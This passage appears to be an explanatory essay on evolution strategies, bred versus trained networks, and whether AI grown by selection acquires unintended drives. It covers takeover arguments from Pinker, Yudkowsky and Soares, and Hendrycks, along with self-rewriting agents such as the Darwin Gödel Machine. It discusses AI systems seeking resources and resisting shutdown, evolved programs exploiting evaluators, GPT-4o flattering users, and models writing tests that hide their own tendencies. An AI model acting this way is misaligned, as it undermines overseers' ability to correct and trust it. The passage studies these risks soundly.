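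It is unclear whether this method counts as selection. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that partway through training, all 30 noisy copies are often worse than the original model, yet the original keeps improving. If the original scores 80 and three copies score 70, 72 and 74, the copies' Z values are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The update moves the original's weights away from the first copy's noise and toward the third's, by less than a tenth of the distance between the original and a copy. A step that small can improve the model even though adding the full amount of noise made every copy worse.

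When the researchers used only the best copy's direction, the model improved more slowly. The normal method discards all 30 copies and keeps a weighted average of their noise. It seems more accurate to call this method gradient descent with very noisy measurements, though Dailey and colleagues call it a new paradigm, different from gradient descent. In their own mathematical model, the expected step points along the gradient. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) also proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that with small enough noise, such updates approach the gradient as networks grow.

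The measurements are so noisy that a model with 7 billion weights moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit it moves in the useful one. This fits the finding in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) that models tuned this way end up much further from their starting weights than models tuned with GRPO. This extra movement may also explain the forgetting, which *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) says researchers have attributed partly to larger weight changes.

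A population of 30 is enough only because gradient descent has already done most of the training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used an even cruder method. They made 5,000 random variants of a trained model, kept the best 50, and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies given the same amount of training computation, although running 50 models takes 50 times as much computation as running one, and part of the gain came from better formatting. The bigger the trained model, the larger the share of random variants that improved on it. In untrained networks, such improvements are so rare that looking for them by random guessing is hopeless.

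Training a model from random weights takes a far larger population. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model this way without backpropagation, using up to 1,048,576 variants at a time. It predicted text slightly better than a different type of network that they trained by gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58). Both results are poor, since good language models need less than 1 bit per byte.

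### Two networks that draw the same skull

Selection might still produce a better kind of network, even if it takes longer. One piece of evidence is a skull image bred on Picbreeder. A second network, trained by gradient descent, reproduces the image almost perfectly but has a much messier internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows what each artificial neuron contributes to the picture. The left and right halves match from early on in the bred network, as if one set of instructions drew both, but only in the final layer of the trained network.

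The researchers suspect that large language models have the same flaw. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three, as if it had no single method for addition. The test was tiny and the model is old. The researchers concede that larger models make fewer such errors, but argue that the internal disorder may remain, which makes their hypothesis hard to test from a model's answers alone.

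The two skulls differ in more than the use of selection. Picbreeder's visitors had no target in mind and their networks grew from very simple ones, whereas the other network had a fixed architecture and was trained to match a single picture. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution to produce similar disorder when it has a single fixed target, so the order in Picbreeder's network may result more from open-ended breeding than from selection.

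Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, followed this up with a simpler case, the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. In their hand-built network, one weight controls the slope of both arms. Retraining it on only positive numbers, with a slightly steeper slope, would steepen the left arm too, so the V would stay symmetric. Most networks trained from scratch have no such weight, so changing one arm distorts the other. In repeated retraining, both the hand-built networks and Picbreeder's forgot much less than ordinary ones.

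The advantage disappeared when the new slope was too far from the old one. When Lehman and Stanley used gradient descent to train new networks to imitate the insides of well-organized ones, the new networks also forgot less. So a network can have this structure without an evolutionary history, though so far gradient descent has produced it only when given a bred or hand-built example to copy.

### Does the origin of a mind predict its drives?

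In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that those who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He describes intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, which doesn't determine what the end is. In his account, people are both clever and competitive because natural selection, a competitive process, produced them. AI comes from design, he argues, so it need not have any of the drives that selection gave to animals.

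Pinker is right that an intelligent system need not be ambitious. Chess programs beat every human player and have shown no sign of ambition. But his argument depends on engineers choosing an AI's goals, and the engineers who make language models choose only a training objective. The models also learn from human writing, which is full of rivalry, deceit and fear of death, so they could pick up animal drives by imitation, without ancestors that competed for food.

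Critics also reply that an AI wouldn't need a drive to dominate to be dangerous. Almost any ambitious goal would give it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Pinker answers that engineers clever enough to build such a system would be unlikely to give it control of the world without testing it. Such testing is reassuring only if it resembles the situations the system will later face.

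Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with which Yudkowsky has long worked, reject the word "designed". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Hillis made a similar point in his 2016 Web of Stories interview, where he said that people know in principle how neural networks recognize objects but would struggle to explain how one recognizes any particular object. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to a much stronger conclusion:

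1. Engineers understand the training process but not the weights it produces.
2. Training rewards behavior, and many different internal drives can produce the same behavior.
3. Natural selection favored reproduction, but people ended up with drives that only roughly served it, so they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.
4. A very capable AI would therefore want things that nobody intended, and would take the resources people need to survive in order to get them.

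The first two steps of the argument are well supported. Two networks that draw the same skull show that identical behavior can come from very different internal structures, although these networks have no drives to compare. Evolved programs have also repeatedly exploited faults in their evaluators.

The third step is an analogy with natural selection, which had much less control over brains than developers have over networks. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers can read and adjust every weight, whereas natural selection could change only genes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that reading billions of numbers isn't the same as understanding them. Yet people bred wolves into mostly obedient dogs without understanding brains. A grown system can be reliable enough in familiar conditions, so anyone who predicts disaster because AI is grown also has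 to show that this reliability would fail in an AI more capable than its testers.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, focuses on selection in the market more than on what happens inside training. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread, and that all three are present in the market for AI. Companies copy and modify successful systems and drop the others. Hendrycks expects this to favor selfish traits, meaning those that help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not anyone wants them.

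Users tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on ratings can make a model more flattering and more popular. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered users too much, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Selection had pushed the model in the direction Hendrycks predicts, but people noticed and reversed the change. They might be slower to reverse a trait that is harder to notice or brings in more money.

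Market selection is also too weak to produce complicated drives by itself. Choosing the best of ten models supplies about 3.3 bits of information, so ten such choices supply about 33 bits, as much as four characters of plain text. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning in 2007 against the idea that corporations evolve. But if training has already produced a harmful trait, a few bits are enough to select a model that has it over one that doesn't.

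### Agents that rewrite themselves

Selection could become stronger if AI systems modified and tested their own successors, because a generation might then take hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an early example. Its name refers to an older theoretical proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

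The system is more likely to choose a parent that scores well and has few working offspring. The parent examines the records of its test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own program. The resulting agents had better editing tools and ways of reviewing their work. On a second set of problems, in several programming languages, the share they solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

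Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improved agents had no role in modifying later ones. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest agent. Both did worse than the full system, which suggests that progress depended both on agents getting better at making modifications and on keeping earlier agents to build on.

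The researchers assume that agents that do better on the test problems are also better at improving themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that relies less on this assumption because it scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while it works on a task.

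People still designed much of the original system. They supplied the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents, none of which the agents could alter. A later system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### Research led by AI

The large AI laboratories now use AI to help make language models. Anthropic says that its model Claude writes most of the company's code, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Writing most of the code doesn't necessarily mean doing most of the research, because someone still has to choose the questions and judge the results.

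When an AI proposes a change to a training method for a stated reason and then tests it, the process looks much more like deliberate design than like mutation. Whether it is design depends partly on whether the stated reason actually produced the proposal. Nobody designed the AI itself in detail, but bridges count as designed even though their engineers' brains came from natural selection and their skills came from learning.

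The designer's origin matters more for Pinker's argument. He expects AI to be safe because engineers decide what it is for. If a model chooses the training data or writes the tests for its successor, it could pass on a tendency that no engineer chose, and tests written by a model with that tendency might not reveal it.
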